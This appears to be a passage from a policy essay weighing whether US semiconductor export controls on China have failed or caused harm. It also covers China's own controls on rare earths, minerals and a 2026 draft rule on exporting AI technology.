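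The claim that the controls hold back developing countries in general is harder to support. Wu and Shen argue that technological hegemony distributes technology unfairly and widens the gap between North and South. But the United States can grant licences for controlled chips, and some countries outside the West have obtained them in large numbers. Huang and Guo describe American plans to send 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Saudi Arabia and to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Both states are rich and on good terms with Washington. The poorest countries mostly lack the money, electricity and trained staff to run such data centres, and would lack them even without the controls. The controls are most likely to hurt countries in the middle, such as Malaysia, which can afford advanced computing and want to buy from both sides.

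Chaisse, a law professor in Hong Kong, notes in *Intertwined economies, diverging systems* (2025) that one advanced chip might depend on American design tools, Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and Taiwanese factories. He expects restrictions by both governments to cause delays, higher prices and a growing chance of two parallel systems, but no complete break for now.

### Whether the controls can fail and still do harm

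Chinese critics often say both that the controls have failed and that they do great damage. China Daily declared in May 2025 that the chip war had "failed to curb China's high-tech development", while the Foreign Ministry still protests the suppression of the same industries. The two claims are compatible if they refer to different periods or goals. A shortage could hurt Chinese companies for several years and still lead to a domestic industry that makes American chips unnecessary. Han and Liu take roughly this view, conceding "short-term obstacles" but arguing that the controls only delay China's progress.

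There is evidence that the controls have harmed both countries. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that American companies are losing market share, and with it revenue they need for research. The controls have limited China's access to equipment essential for making next-generation chips.

Chinese developers have nevertheless built strong models. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, places DeepSeek's V4-Pro among the world's ten best. Marina Zhang (2026), in a commentary for an Australian research institute, treats the April 2026 release of V4 as a sign of Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, from models and software to domestic chips. Domestic chips are more relevant to the American rules than the business software and 5G components in Han and Liu's article. But the release of one model doesn't show that Chinese factories can supply enough chips for the largest training runs.

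Other examples of Chinese success are weaker evidence than they seem. China Daily celebrated Xiaomi's 3-nanometre phone processor as an answer to the chip war. Xiaomi designed the processor, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it, and the controls on equipment are meant to stop China from manufacturing advanced chips itself.

FDD points out that the Chinese Communist Party wanted self-reliance long before the US chip export controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees, but finds that the controls clearly accelerated the drive for self-reliance and made limited progress towards their own goals.

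The evidence suggests that the controls have not stopped China from building excellent models, but have made it harder for its companies to get the best chips and the machines for making them. The claim of total failure is therefore too strong. It could become true if Chinese factories learn to make enough advanced chips, but how long that would take is uncertain. A government that expects AI to change military power soon may accept the controls' drawbacks for even a short delay.

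### China's own restrictions

Beijing also limits exports of goods that other countries need. Chaisse discusses its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, alongside the American chip rules, and notes that both governments justify their measures on national security grounds. China's rare-earth controls have been even more effective. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that they "spooked" the Trump administration into a technological détente. Guo called the American rule economic coercion, a term that ordinarily also covers pressure that makes another government change its policy.

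In October 2025, China also announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This was the same kind of claim over foreign-made products that Chinese officials condemn as long-arm jurisdiction. China suspended the rule a month later.

One Chinese reply comes from Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing who is not on the CIIS staff. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, Cui considers the American export control system broad, discriminatory and unpredictable, and the Chinese one more restrained and, in principle, non-discriminatory, with regard for legitimate trade. Defenders can add that the United States restricted chips first. These are reasons to see China's controls as milder or as retaliation, but they don't support a general objection to using control over supplies for political ends.

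In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on AI technology. Rong reports that the draft covers 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power, and would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26. The core technology of a large model would be restricted if the model used at least 10^26 computing operations, had at least two trillion parameters or ranked among the world's ten best. Ordinary use of Chinese AI services abroad would stay unrestricted, as would technology already in the public domain through open-source release. China's Commerce Ministry says the draft follows international practice and guards against risks.

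With those exemptions, foreigners could still use and modify China's open models, which makes the rule meaningfully different from a ban on selling chips. But a model's rank doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. Restricting technology because it is among the best in the world protects a lead, which Chinese critics call hegemony when Washington does it.
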